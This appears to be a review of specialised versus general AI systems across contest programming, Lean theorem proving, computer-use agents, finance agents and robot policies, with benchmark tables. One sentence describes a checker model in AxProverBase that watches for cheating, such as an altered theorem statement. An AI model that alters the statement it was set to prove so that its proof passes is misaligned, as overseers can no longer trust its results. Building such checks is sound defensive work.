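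Before specialisation, a single attempt by Nano at each IOI 2025 problem earned 130 points on average. Fine-tuning raised this to 280 and reinforcement learning to 291. The rest of the improvement came from a new strategy called GenCorrect, which has up to five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and software picks ten that differ as much as possible. If C is the set already picked, the next choice is the program c that maximises

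min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)],

where sim measures how similar the text of two programs is. A program with a similarity of 0.9 to one earlier choice and 0.2 to another gets only 0.1, because the closest match counts. The software then sorts the remaining programs into groups around these ten, and submits the best-formed program from each group. The contest returns a score for every subtask. The next prompt contains these scores and some of the earlier programs, and tells the model to choose one subtask that is still unsolved. Five rounds of ten use up the 50 submissions.

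GenCorrect differs from o1-ioi's 2024 strategy mainly in its use of feedback. In 2024, the results of earlier submissions affected which program the developers submitted next, but o1-ioi had written all its programs beforehand and never saw the results. With GenCorrect, Nano-CC scored 468 points on IOI 2025, above the gold threshold of 438.3, and Ultra-CC scored 502.

NVIDIA's team then prepared Ultra-CC for IOI 2026, using the 2025 problems to choose their settings. They replaced DeepSeek's worked solutions with those of a stronger general model, GLM-5.2. They also compressed Ultra-CC, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score by 6.6 percentage points. They used the extra speed to write 1,000 programs in the last round, and had the model write test inputs to choose among them, much as OpenAI had done in 2024.

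The system scored 535.4. The gold threshold was 361.12, and People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that the best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public, with the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. But it was not an official entry, and the IOI did not supervise it. It also used up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors, so the contest was not equal in computing power.

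The late adaptations may have contributed little. Ficek and colleagues later ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. It scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.72, and the live score was within that range.

### How much the specialisation was worth

Ficek and colleagues conclude that a small specialised model can beat a much larger general one, and that a strong base model with a little specialised training can beat a small model with a lot. Both conclusions concern single attempts, so the comparison excludes GenCorrect. LiveCodeBench Pro is another collection of contest problems.

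| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, general | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra, general | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Nano-CC beat the general Ultra on the IOI problems and was slightly behind on the other two tests, which is impressive for a model about a twentieth of the size. But GLM-5.2 beat Nano-CC easily on all three, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which generated Nano-CC's training examples, beat it on two. The specialisation mostly transferred the skill of a good general model to a small one that is cheap to run, which is useful but requires someone to build the good general model first.

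Concentrating on one subject seems to help a small model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from the same pretrained model as Nano, but trained it on mathematics, science, conversation and tool use as well as programming. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, the resulting model scored 37.2% on a single attempt at IOI 2025, against 48.5% for Nano-CC, though part of the gap may be due to Nano-CC's newer training examples. Yang and colleagues' model could do a much wider range of tasks, and with their own strategy of repeated attempts it reached 439.28 points, just enough for gold.

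Yang and colleagues also faced a conflict in their training method, because they trained on one subject after another and scores in earlier subjects sometimes fell. To recover the lost scores, they kept the version of the model that had been best at each subject and trained the final model to imitate it in that subject. That model beat Nano on nearly all of their tests. This is some evidence that developers can carry a specialist's gains back into a general model, even a small one, with extra work.

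The evidence for starting from a strong base is more consistent, since Ultra-CC beat Nano-CC on all three tests after fine-tuning on far fewer examples. After one round of GenCorrect, Ultra-CC was behind, with 343.9 points against 360.6, but after five it was 34 points ahead, so it apparently made better use of the feedback. However, Ultra-CC is a larger model and needs more computation to process each example and produce each answer, so a developer with little computing power might reasonably prefer Nano-CC.

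The stronger model also gained less from specialisation. On IOI 2025, special training added 26.8 percentage points to Nano's single-attempt score and 5.2 to Ultra's. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there were only two models and they received different amounts of training. But it fits the rest of the results, in which Ultra-CC's training added about 31 points out of 600 and GenCorrect added nearly 200. The specialisation that returned in 2026 was therefore mostly the hand-built strategy rather than the specialised model. Ficek and colleagues report GenCorrect's results for their own two models. Running it on GLM-5.2 would show whether the special training was useful at all when a better general model was available.

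### The next general models

Within about three months of IOI 2026, general models had done better without any such strategy. *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, gives each model the problems from three years of the contest inside OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent. The model can write and run its own tests, but the conditions are stricter than the students' because it submits only one program per problem and gets no scores along the way. By 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100%. Models may have seen the older problems in training, but Vals AI says the 2026 problems became public only after the models on its leaderboard had been trained, and Argon got full marks on that set too. NVIDIA's score of 535.4 is equivalent to 89%. Argon took about 24 minutes and cost $5.31 per problem.

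In both cases, a hand-built strategy gave a model a temporary lead, and a later general model did better without it. This fits what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods with more computation eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge of a particular subject. El-Kishky and colleagues say that they built on what they had learned from o1-ioi, and o3 visibly did some of what the old strategy had done. There is no comparable evidence that Google or OpenAI learned anything from GenCorrect. Their models may have become so good at programming that a selection strategy could no longer improve their results.

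The specialised work does not seem to have held back the general work, and at OpenAI it probably helped. Contest programming is a favourable case, though. Computers can mark the answers, as in theorem proving, so developers can run reinforcement learning on a very large scale, and the leading companies want their general models to be good at programming anyway. General models might take much longer to catch up with specialised ones in a field with few practice problems or no customers.

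## Theorem proving: specialised provers and a general coding agent

Computers can check proofs even more strictly than they can check contest programs. A program may pass every test and still fail on an untested input, whereas a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Several companies have trained specialised systems to write proofs for these checkers. Since late 2025, these systems have competed with general models that were simply given tools.

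### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that their readers can supply. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in full. This one shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
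```

The first line states the theorem that if two natural numbers, a and b, are both even, then a + b is even. Lean's library defines an even number as one that equals some number plus itself, so the next two lines name those numbers m and n, which gives a = m + m and b = n + n. The last line supplies m + n as the number that equals a + b when added to itself, and calls a built-in procedure, omega, to do the arithmetic. If the line supplied m alone, Lean would report an error there. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof.

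Proofs can build on Mathlib, a library that volunteers maintain. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts it at more than 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions. Even so, a formal proof can be very long. One problem from the 2025 Putnam exam, a contest for North American undergraduates, requires knowing that cos x never exceeds 1 − 4x²/π² between 0 and π/2. A graph makes this obvious, but *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (Axiom, 2026) reports that this step was the heaviest part of the Lean proof by Axiom's system.

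Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming problems with formal descriptions of what each program should do. They found arguable errors in 80 of the descriptions, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. A correct proof of a wrong statement is of little use, so people still have to read the statements.

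### From AlphaProof to Deep Think

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), secondary-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, described in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean. People had written too few formal proofs to train it on, so Google DeepMind fine-tuned its general model, Gemini, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them by searching over possible steps, using the learning method that taught the program AlphaZero to play chess and Go. Whenever Lean confirmed a proof, training made the model more likely to find similar ones. Training continued for weeks before the contest and during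 it, when AlphaProof practised on variations of the contest problems until it could solve the originals.

AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. A language model proposed extra points and lines, and a separate program used exact rules to work out what followed. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the system solved 84% of the geometry problems from 25 years of the IMO, compared with 54% for its predecessor.

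Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but other problems took up to three days.

In 2025 Google DeepMind entered Gemini Deep Think in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). This version of its general model explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. It read the official problems, wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and scored 35 points within the students' time limit. It differed from the public product. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that DeepMind gave it additional reinforcement learning on reasoning and theorem-proving data,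 access to a selected collection of good solutions, and some tips on approaching IMO problems. Only the tips were specific to the contest, but preparing the model for mathematics in general is still a kind of specialisation. The IMO's coordinators marked the answers but did not examine the system.

The general route had overtaken the specialised one in a year, without needing translators. The comparison was not controlled, because Google's general models had also improved in the meantime. But Google DeepMind had also tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems and found the results promising.

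The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got full marks from the IMO's own graders in 2026. Only seven of the 666 students matched them. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and reported a perfect 42 points for all four. These results are weaker evidence because agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026). Axiom specialises in mathematics and the other three sell general models, so by the summer of 2026 IMO scores no longer distinguished specialist systems from general ones.

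### Numina-Lean-Agent

The clearest test of a general agent in formal proof was the Putnam exam of December 2025, which has 12 problems. Three specialised systems attempted it. Harmonic's Aristotle combines a language model trained for proofs with a search over possible steps and reasoning in ordinary language. ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 by large-scale reinforcement learning in which the model used Lean and related tools. Axiom's AxiomProver is a group of cooperating agents, and Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) say the company trains its own models.

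Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, trained nothing. They took Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, ran it on the general model Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it four tools:

- An interface to Lean shows the agent what remains to be proved at any point in a file, returns error messages, and tries several possible next steps at once.
- A search engine called LeanDex finds relevant theorems in Mathlib and other libraries from a description in ordinary language.
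- An "informal prover" writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. One copy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafts it and another checks it three times. If any check fails, the first copy revises the draft, for up to 20 rounds.
- A "discussion partner" lets the agent ask other companies' models for advice when it is stuck.

The agent chose when to use each tool. It solved all 12 problems, as many as AxiomProver and two more than Aristotle. The table totals the solving times that Liu and colleagues report. The middle column covers the ten problems that all four systems solved.

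| System | Problems solved | Hours on the ten shared problems | Hours on problem A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 10 | 19.6 | not solved |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | 34.0 | not solved |
| AxiomProver | 12 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 25.7 | 34.0 |

Numina-Lean-Agent's times are respectable given that it worked sequentially. Liu and colleagues budgeted about $50 for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, for a total of about $1,800.

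A5 is about the ups and downs in a rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to n. With three numbers, only 1, 2, 3 goes up twice, but two arrangements go up and then down (1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1). The solver has to show that alternating patterns are always the most common. The agent repeatedly got stuck on this claim. Liu and colleagues suspected that its working text had grown too long for the agent to follow instructions well, so they gave the claim to a subagent, a fresh copy of the agent that worked on nothing else. The subagent asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a hint, tried to turn the hint into a Lean proof, and repeated this until the proof passed.

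Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. It solved four problems without the informal prover, eleven with it, and twelve with subagents as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from a second general model writing ordinary mathematics. On problem B4, they compared drafts that Gemini revised after criticism with the same number of independent drafts. The revised drafts led to a complete formal proof within five rounds, while the independent ones had not produced one after ten.

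Numina-Lean-Agent matched AxiomProver's score under somewhat easier conditions. Axiom's staff received the problems from an official proctor during the exam, and AxiomProver solved eight by the end of it and the other four in the following days. Liu and colleagues worked without that deadline, set larger budgets for the hardest problems, and devised the subagents after earlier attempts at A5 had failed. But they blocked internet searches, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 before the exam, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

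Numina-Lean-Agent was also useful outside contests. Working with it, two human experts took less than two weeks to formalise a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, from mathematical analysis, in more than 8,000 lines of Lean. One formal statement was false for a space of dimension zero, and the agent noticed this and added the missing assumption. Liu and colleagues say that earlier provers, given a doubtful statement, could typically only try to prove both it and its negation. The agent's longer proofs were wordy and clumsy, and it once failed completely because of a conversion between real and non-negative real numbers that a mathematician would hardly notice.

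### Why a programming tool could prove theorems

Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025 as an assistant for programmers. It lets a model read and edit files, run commands and see their output, so the model can write a program, run it and fix the errors. The same procedure works for Lean proofs without any change, because a Lean proof is also a file that a computer accepts or rejects with an error message. Anyone can connect further software to the agent through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol, which Liu and colleagues used for their tools.

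Anthropic soon presented Claude Code as more than a programming tool. In September 2025 it changed the name of its toolkit for building on Claude Code to the Claude Agent SDK, explaining that its own staff also used the tool for research, making videos and taking notes. In January 2026 it released Cowork, the same kind of agent for people who do not program, which can work on the documents in a folder.

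The models changed in the same direction. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (2025) lists software engineering and the use of tools and computers as the model's most prominent strengths. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists gains in programming, computer use, long office tasks, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. A product for one profession thus became a general one, mainly because the ability to act, check and correct is useful in most computer work.

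### Which parts did the work

Numina-Lean-Agent has so many parts that it is hard to say how much each contributes. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler system, AxProverBase, whose parts were added one at a time. A general model proposes a proof and Lean tries to compile it. If Lean accepts the proof, a second model checks for cheating, such as an altered theorem. If Lean rejects the proof, the errors go back to the first model for another attempt, up to 50 times.

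They tested the parts on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems in Lean. Sending back the errors helped most, and memory came second. The best kind of memory was a short set of notes that the model rewrote after each attempt. With these notes, the model proved 7% more theorems than it did when it kept the last five attempts in full, at a 20% lower total cost. Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped least.

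The choice of model mattered greatly, but only inside this loop. Without feedback, every general model tested solved about 5% of the problems in 20 attempts. With feedback, the Claude models solved about three times as many as the Gemini models, and the stronger model in each family gained more than the weaker one. The Gemini models often referred to parts of Mathlib that were from older versions or had never existed. This caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 0.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In NVIDIA's contest-programming work, by contrast, the stronger model gained less from specialised training. Both results would make sense if a strong model already has most of the knowledge that such training supplies but still needs a way to find its mistakes.

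Requena and colleagues then compared AxProverBase, running on Claude Opus 4.5, with published results for other systems. The first three models in the table are specialists trained to write Lean proofs. The number in brackets, where known, is how many separate attempts a system had at each problem.

| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H (algebra) | LeanCat (category theory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7.1% (1,024) | 3.0% (64) | 9.0% (32) |
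| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13.0% (184) | 2.0% (64) | 5.0% (32) |
| Kimina-Prover | 1.5% (192) | 2.0% (64) | 2.0% (32) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without the loop | | | 12.0% (4) |
| AxProverBase | 54.7% (1) | 66.0% (1) | 59.0% (1) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% | 80.0% | |

One run of AxProverBase includes up to 50 rounds of correction, so the numbers in brackets are not equivalent. It could also search the web, where discussions of old Putnam problems are easy to find. Even so, the last column shows that Opus 4.5 without the loop was only slightly better than the best trained specialist, and with the loop it solved nearly five times as many problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 is the important exception. ByteDance trained it for this work, and it clearly beat AxProverBase on both tests. But ByteDance also trained it to use feedback from Lean and spent up to ten days of processor time per problem, while AxProverBase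 cost $12.60 per problem on average.

Sosso and colleagues found the same pattern in proofs that a program does what its formal description requires. In an early experiment, they asked several systems to write such proofs for programs from CLEVER and a similar collection, VERINA. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, for example, a proof would show that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list exceeds it. The table covers the problems they had found to be free of errors.

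| System | CLEVER (32 problems) | VERINA (183 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 32 | 159 |
| Claude Code with Lean tools | 31 | 136 |
| Aristotle | 28 | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover | 7 | 34 |
| Grind, a procedure built into Lean | 5 | 33 |

Kimina-Prover, a large language model trained for Lean, barely beat Grind, which uses no language model. But the comparison was unfair to Kimina-Prover because it had one attempt without feedback from Lean, while the agents could correct their mistakes and Claude Code had three separate attempts. Sosso and colleagues think that Kimina-Prover might do much better with feedback. Aristotle, a specialised prover that checks its steps as it goes, came close to Claude Code. The table therefore shows a large gap between systems with and without feedback, and a small one between general and specialised systems.

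### What was specialised and what was general

In Numina-Lean-Agent and AxProverBase, the specialised parts are Lean itself, the tools for searching its libraries, and the procedure for trying and correcting proofs. The models are general, and users can replace them. Requena and colleagues point out that a better model improves the prover at once, while a model trained on one version of Lean and Mathlib may soon be out of date. Much of the specialised part also existed before anyone connected a language model to it. Mathematicians wrote Mathlib for their own use, and Lean checks human and machine proofs in the same way.

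The models may be less general than this makes them sound. Requena and colleagues recall that a few years ago general models could hardly write Lean, so developers often had to fine-tune them for it. Today's models have learned it during their ordinary training, either from the growing amount of Lean on the internet or because their developers wanted them to. Some of the specialisation may therefore have moved into the general model, much as o3 took over part of a hand-built contest strategy. Still, there is little sign that the methods conflict, since these models improved at programming and office work while learning to write Lean.

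By October 2026, Humanize, a prover built on general coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had solved every problem in PutnamBench, according to *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026). *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a set of contest programs with formal descriptions, typically in three minutes and for about a dollar. VeriContest's creators had found that writing proofs was the hardest part for leading models. With Lean's feedback, this was no longer true, and even small, cheap models proved the most difficult theorems.

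Specialised systems still have two advantages, one of which is cost. *RAIN* (2026) presents a system for Rocq, another proof checker, and compares it with general coding agents that run on the same kind of model. The general agents did very well, but RAIN was much cheaper on the theorems that both could prove. RAIN's specialisation is in its procedure, so this is an advantage for a specialised scaffold and is not evidence about specialised training.

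The other advantage is on the hardest problems. Lean's *AI formalization leaderboard* collects difficult theorems, many from recent research, for which entrants must write formal proofs. Axiom's prover leads with 264 solved. ByteDance's Seed Prover led an earlier version with 45. These rankings show that specialist companies are still competitive, but not why, because entrants choose how much computation to use. The rankings also put Aristotle at a disadvantage, because the leaderboard's maintainer usually dropped problems that Aristotle could solve in one query.

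Axiom sees no conflict between specialising in mathematics and pursuing general intelligence. Its founder, Carina Hong, says in *AGI needs formal reasoning*, an interview with the investment firm Madrona, that "math is AGI". She expects a system that masters mathematics to move on to programming, then engineering, then everything else. This is the convergence claim made by a specialist company, and it suits Axiom, which has to persuade investors that mathematics is a large market. Axiom does have real results in mathematics, though. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five journals had accepted articles based on AxiomProver's proofs by May 2026.

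### Open problems

Contest problems have known solutions, and a system that solves them may still be unable to do research. In April 2026, Ju and colleagues described two agents, both specialised through their scaffolds, that settled an algebra question D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. The first, Rethlas, ran on Codex with the general model GPT-5.4. It worked in ordinary language and followed a list of habits that mathematicians use, such as trying small examples and looking for counterexamples. It also searched a database of 13.6 million mathematical statements and found a key result for the proof. The second, Archon, translated the argument into Lean and filled gaps in it, with essentially no human help.

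Scaffolds made a difference at this level. On another unpublished problem, Rethlas found a proof, while GPT-5.5 Pro, a newer general model in its ordinary web version, produced one that was completely wrong. Google DeepMind built a similar research agent, Aletheia, around Deep Think and reports that it reasoned better with less computation (Google DeepMind, 2026). In June 2026 the best AI system solved six of ten new research problems in the First Proof test. Castelvecchi (2026) concluded in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that AI still fell short of top mathematicians.

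General models were improving quickly, however, so a June 2026 result may not hold for later models. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of unpublished research-level problems, Ju and colleagues report single-attempt scores of 4% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 15% for GPT-5 and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved an open problem in combinatorics from FrontierMath's "moderately interesting" category. Axiom's specialised prover had also settled open questions, including Fel's conjecture in algebra, and written the proofs in Lean.

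## Computer, finance and robot agents: specialists against a generalist

The contest programmers and theorem provers mostly came from different developers with different models and budgets, so it is hard to tell how much specialisation itself contributed. Three experiments allow a closer comparison because each tests specialists against a generalist within one system. The specialists did better in all three, but in one of them the generalist moved ahead after a change in the training method.

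### One agent for five programs

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to get such an agent to learn unfamiliar software without human examples. They started with UI-TARS, an open agent with 7 billion weights, and chose five programs: the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC, the slide editor Impress and the word processor Writer.

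Their method uses two helper models. A task writer sets the agent simple exercises in a program and keeps a guidebook to the program that grows as the agent explores. A judge then checks the screenshots of each attempt and marks every action as right or wrong. It needs the whole sequence because a final message such as "your flight is booked" does not show whether the agent chose the right date. Reinforcement learning makes the right actions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, the task writer sets harder exercises, and the cycle repeats. Sun and colleagues stopped after three rounds because the gains had levelled off.

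They trained five specialists this way, one per program, and a single generalist on all five programs at once. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each completed. The last two rows are for a second attempt at a generalist.

| System | VS Code | GIMP | Impress | VLC | Writer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS before training | 13.0 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Five specialists, each on its own program | 37.7 | 38.5 | 22.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
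| Generalist trained directly | 36.2 | 39.7 | 19.9 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 30.6 |
| Generalist after imitating the specialists | 30.4 | 37.2 | 18.4 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| The same generalist after further training | 40.5 | 42.3 | 22.7 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |

The specialists beat the directly trained generalist by 1.6 points. Two older training methods produced the same order, with gaps of 0.8 and 2.2 points, so the generalist's disadvantage is probably real but small. There were only 136 test tasks, and in an average run the specialists solved about 41, the directly trained generalist 39 and the final generalist 44. The final generalist was still far behind people, who completed 74.5%.

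### Why the order of training mattered

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Sun and colleagues had each specialist work through exercises from its own training and kept about 3,500 successful attempts, including the specialists' written reasoning. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of UI-TARS on these examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on all five programs.

Imitation alone produced the weakest of the trained agents, and reinforcement learning alone produced a better one. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning produced an agent that beat every specialist on its own program. Sun and colleagues explain that the untrained agent struggled to learn in five programs at once, whereas the agent first trained by imitation already had better planning and some knowledge of each program.

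Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that a model sometimes takes, which suggests why this would help. UI-TARS initially completed about one Writer task in 23, so the judge had few good attempts to reward, and what the model learned in GIMP may have disturbed what it was learning in Writer (negative transfer). A specialist has to learn the basics of only one program. Once the generalist has copied a workable way of using each program, it can improve by practice. Copying alone doesn't show the model what happens when it acts differently. In a separate test on VS Code, imitating correct actions brought the agent to 23.2%, reinforcement learning to 34.8%, and penalties for wrong actions to 37.7%.

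This result looks like a training problem rather than a lasting limit, because the final generalist has the same number of weights as each specialist, so a model of that size had room for all five skills. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the order of training and how much from the amount. The final agent drew on the training of five specialists, the imitation and another round of reinforcement learning, and the paper's main results include no direct generalist trained with the same total computation. The tasks were also short. An expert needs fewer than 20 steps for any of them, and the method might perform differently on work that takes hours.

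Distillation also works in the other direction, from a general model to a specialist. Sun and colleagues made their judge by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 860 evaluations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, all of them about the web browser Chrome. The skill it learned carried over fairly well to office and professional programs. When it judged an attempt at a task in one of those programs successful, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o.

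### An auction for the right to act

*Economy of Minds* trains no model weights. Its agents, which bid for the right to work on parts of a problem, all run on the same language model and differ only in their written instructions, which tell each agent when to bid and what to do.

At every step, the agents whose conditions apply enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it and keeps any reward the task provides. Suppose one agent bids 2 to find a company's annual report, a second bids 3 to extract the revenue figure, and a third bids 4 to submit the answer, which earns a reward of 10. The first agent pays 2 and receives 3, the second pays 3 and receives 4, and the third pays 4 and receives 10. All three make a profit, though only the third receives the task's reward. An agent that leaves the work in a useless state receives nothing from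 later agents.

Agents also pay rent, and the system replaces those that run out of money with altered copies of rich agents or corrected versions of bankrupt ones. A newcomer bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, so it acts at least once, and its bid then stays fixed. If it bid more than its work is worth, it eventually goes bankrupt.

The finance experiment used 30 questions about company filings to develop the agents and 20 to test them. Each specialist had one of four tools: a search of official filings, a web search, a page reader or a store of saved documents. The specialists averaged 52.5%, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45.0%, a difference of one or two questions. In another run, a generalist with every tool joined the auction. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth questions, then shrank back to a single copy, while the specialists in filings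 and web search each grew to between five and eight copies.

The generalist's instructions began as a few rules on how to use the tools and an order to search before answering. Successive revisions added rules to break the question into parts, cover every year, prefer company totals to regional figures, trace each number to its source, keep accounting definitions consistent, and check whether the answer was plausible. Each rule is sensible, but together they produced an agent that was cautious about everything and did not excel at any task. The filings specialist also acquired rules, but these all addressed mistakes it was likely to make, such as reading the wrong fiscal year or taking one division's figure for the whole company's.

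The auction probably added to the generalist's difficulties. Each agent has one fixed bid, which suits a specialist whose job is always worth about the same. A generalist is worth more in some situations than in others, but it has to bid the same amount in all of them. Letting agents vary their bids might have helped the generalist, although the designers report that the other bidding schemes they tried worked less well overall.

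Some specialists also became more general. On a set of open-ended science problems, an agent assigned to do calculations gradually took over checks from a separate verifier, such as whether there were enough equations to determine the unknowns. Its descendants produced nine of the eleven successful attempts, and many later successes needed only two or three roles. Dividing the work among agents helped less as one agent's instructions improved.

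The generalist's disadvantage came from its instructions, not its training, so the disadvantage may not last. A model that followed long instructions more reliably would be hurt less by having many duties.

### One robot policy or many

In robotics the gap was much larger. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a policy called A²-WLA and trained it on 20,000 demonstrations of 100 simulated household tasks, such as turning on a radio, cooking hot dogs and putting away toys. They compared this shared policy with a set of policies, each trained on a subset of the tasks, and gave each system ten attempts at every task.

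| System | Successes in 1,000 attempts | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | 272 | 70 |
| A bank of specialised policies | 406 | 80 |
| The bank plus a general model that helps it recover from mistakes | 454 | 88 |

Specialisation does not account for the whole difference between 27.2% and 40.6%. Liang and colleagues used earlier tests to choose the policy and settings for each task, so the bank also benefited from choosing among versions. They fixed these choices before the reported runs, but a robot in a real home would meet tasks that had not been tested. The bank also had far more weights in total, although only one version runs at a time. For the first 50 tasks, it consisted of 25 separately trained versions of the policy, which succeeded in 37.4% of attempts, against 25.6% for the single version.

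The same work contains evidence for broad training. On a subset of 12 tasks, a policy that started from an ordinary vision-and-language model succeeded in 13.3% of attempts, while one that started from weights already trained on all 100 tasks succeeded in 39.7%. The 100 tasks included the 12, so some of the gain may come from extra practice on them. But a policy trained on many tasks also coped with events that the demonstrations for a task had not covered. While carrying a boxing glove to a washing machine, the robot dropped it, bent down, picked it up and finished the job. Liang and colleagues think the policy adapted skills from other tasks, though they cannot identify which ones.

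The best specialists here therefore start as generalists, and it is unclear why narrowing them at the end helps. One policy of this size may be unable to perform 100 tasks precisely enough, which would be a lasting limit for small models. Or the shared policy may only have needed more training. To find out, someone would have to train a shared policy with as many weights and as much computation as the whole bank. Liang and colleagues suggest distilling the bank into one policy but have not tested it. Sun and colleagues' success with distillation is encouraging, although five computer programs are much less for one policy to learn than 100 tasks, and clicking a button requires less precision than hanging a picture.

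### A general model at the controls

A²-WLA's shared policy is general only by the standards of robotics. In September 2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a more general competitor, made by connecting ordinary language models directly to a simulated two-armed robot. The model received camera images and chose where the hands should go next, and simple software worked out the joint movements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no robot training for the purpose, completed 22.48% of attempts on the RoboDojo benchmark, more than any of the 40 specially trained policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The table compares Astra with the best of them, DM0.5.

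| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New situations | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

Astra won on tasks that depend on understanding. It arranged blocks to solve an equation in 40% of attempts, which no trained policy ever managed. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, while DM0.5 succeeded 59.3% of the time. The comparison slightly favoured Astra, because it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and the trained policies did not. The result also does not hold for general models as a class, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash had completion rates of only 0.88% and 1.92% with the same software.

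Progress since then has been quick. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine general models on six tasks with real robot arms. Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days, and the lowest cost of completing a step of a task fell by a factor of 6.2. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, so the score can double only about once more before it reaches 100%. Most of the score came from partial progress, and complete success was still fairly rare. In 180 attempts at one task, standing bottles upright, no model got two bottles standing.

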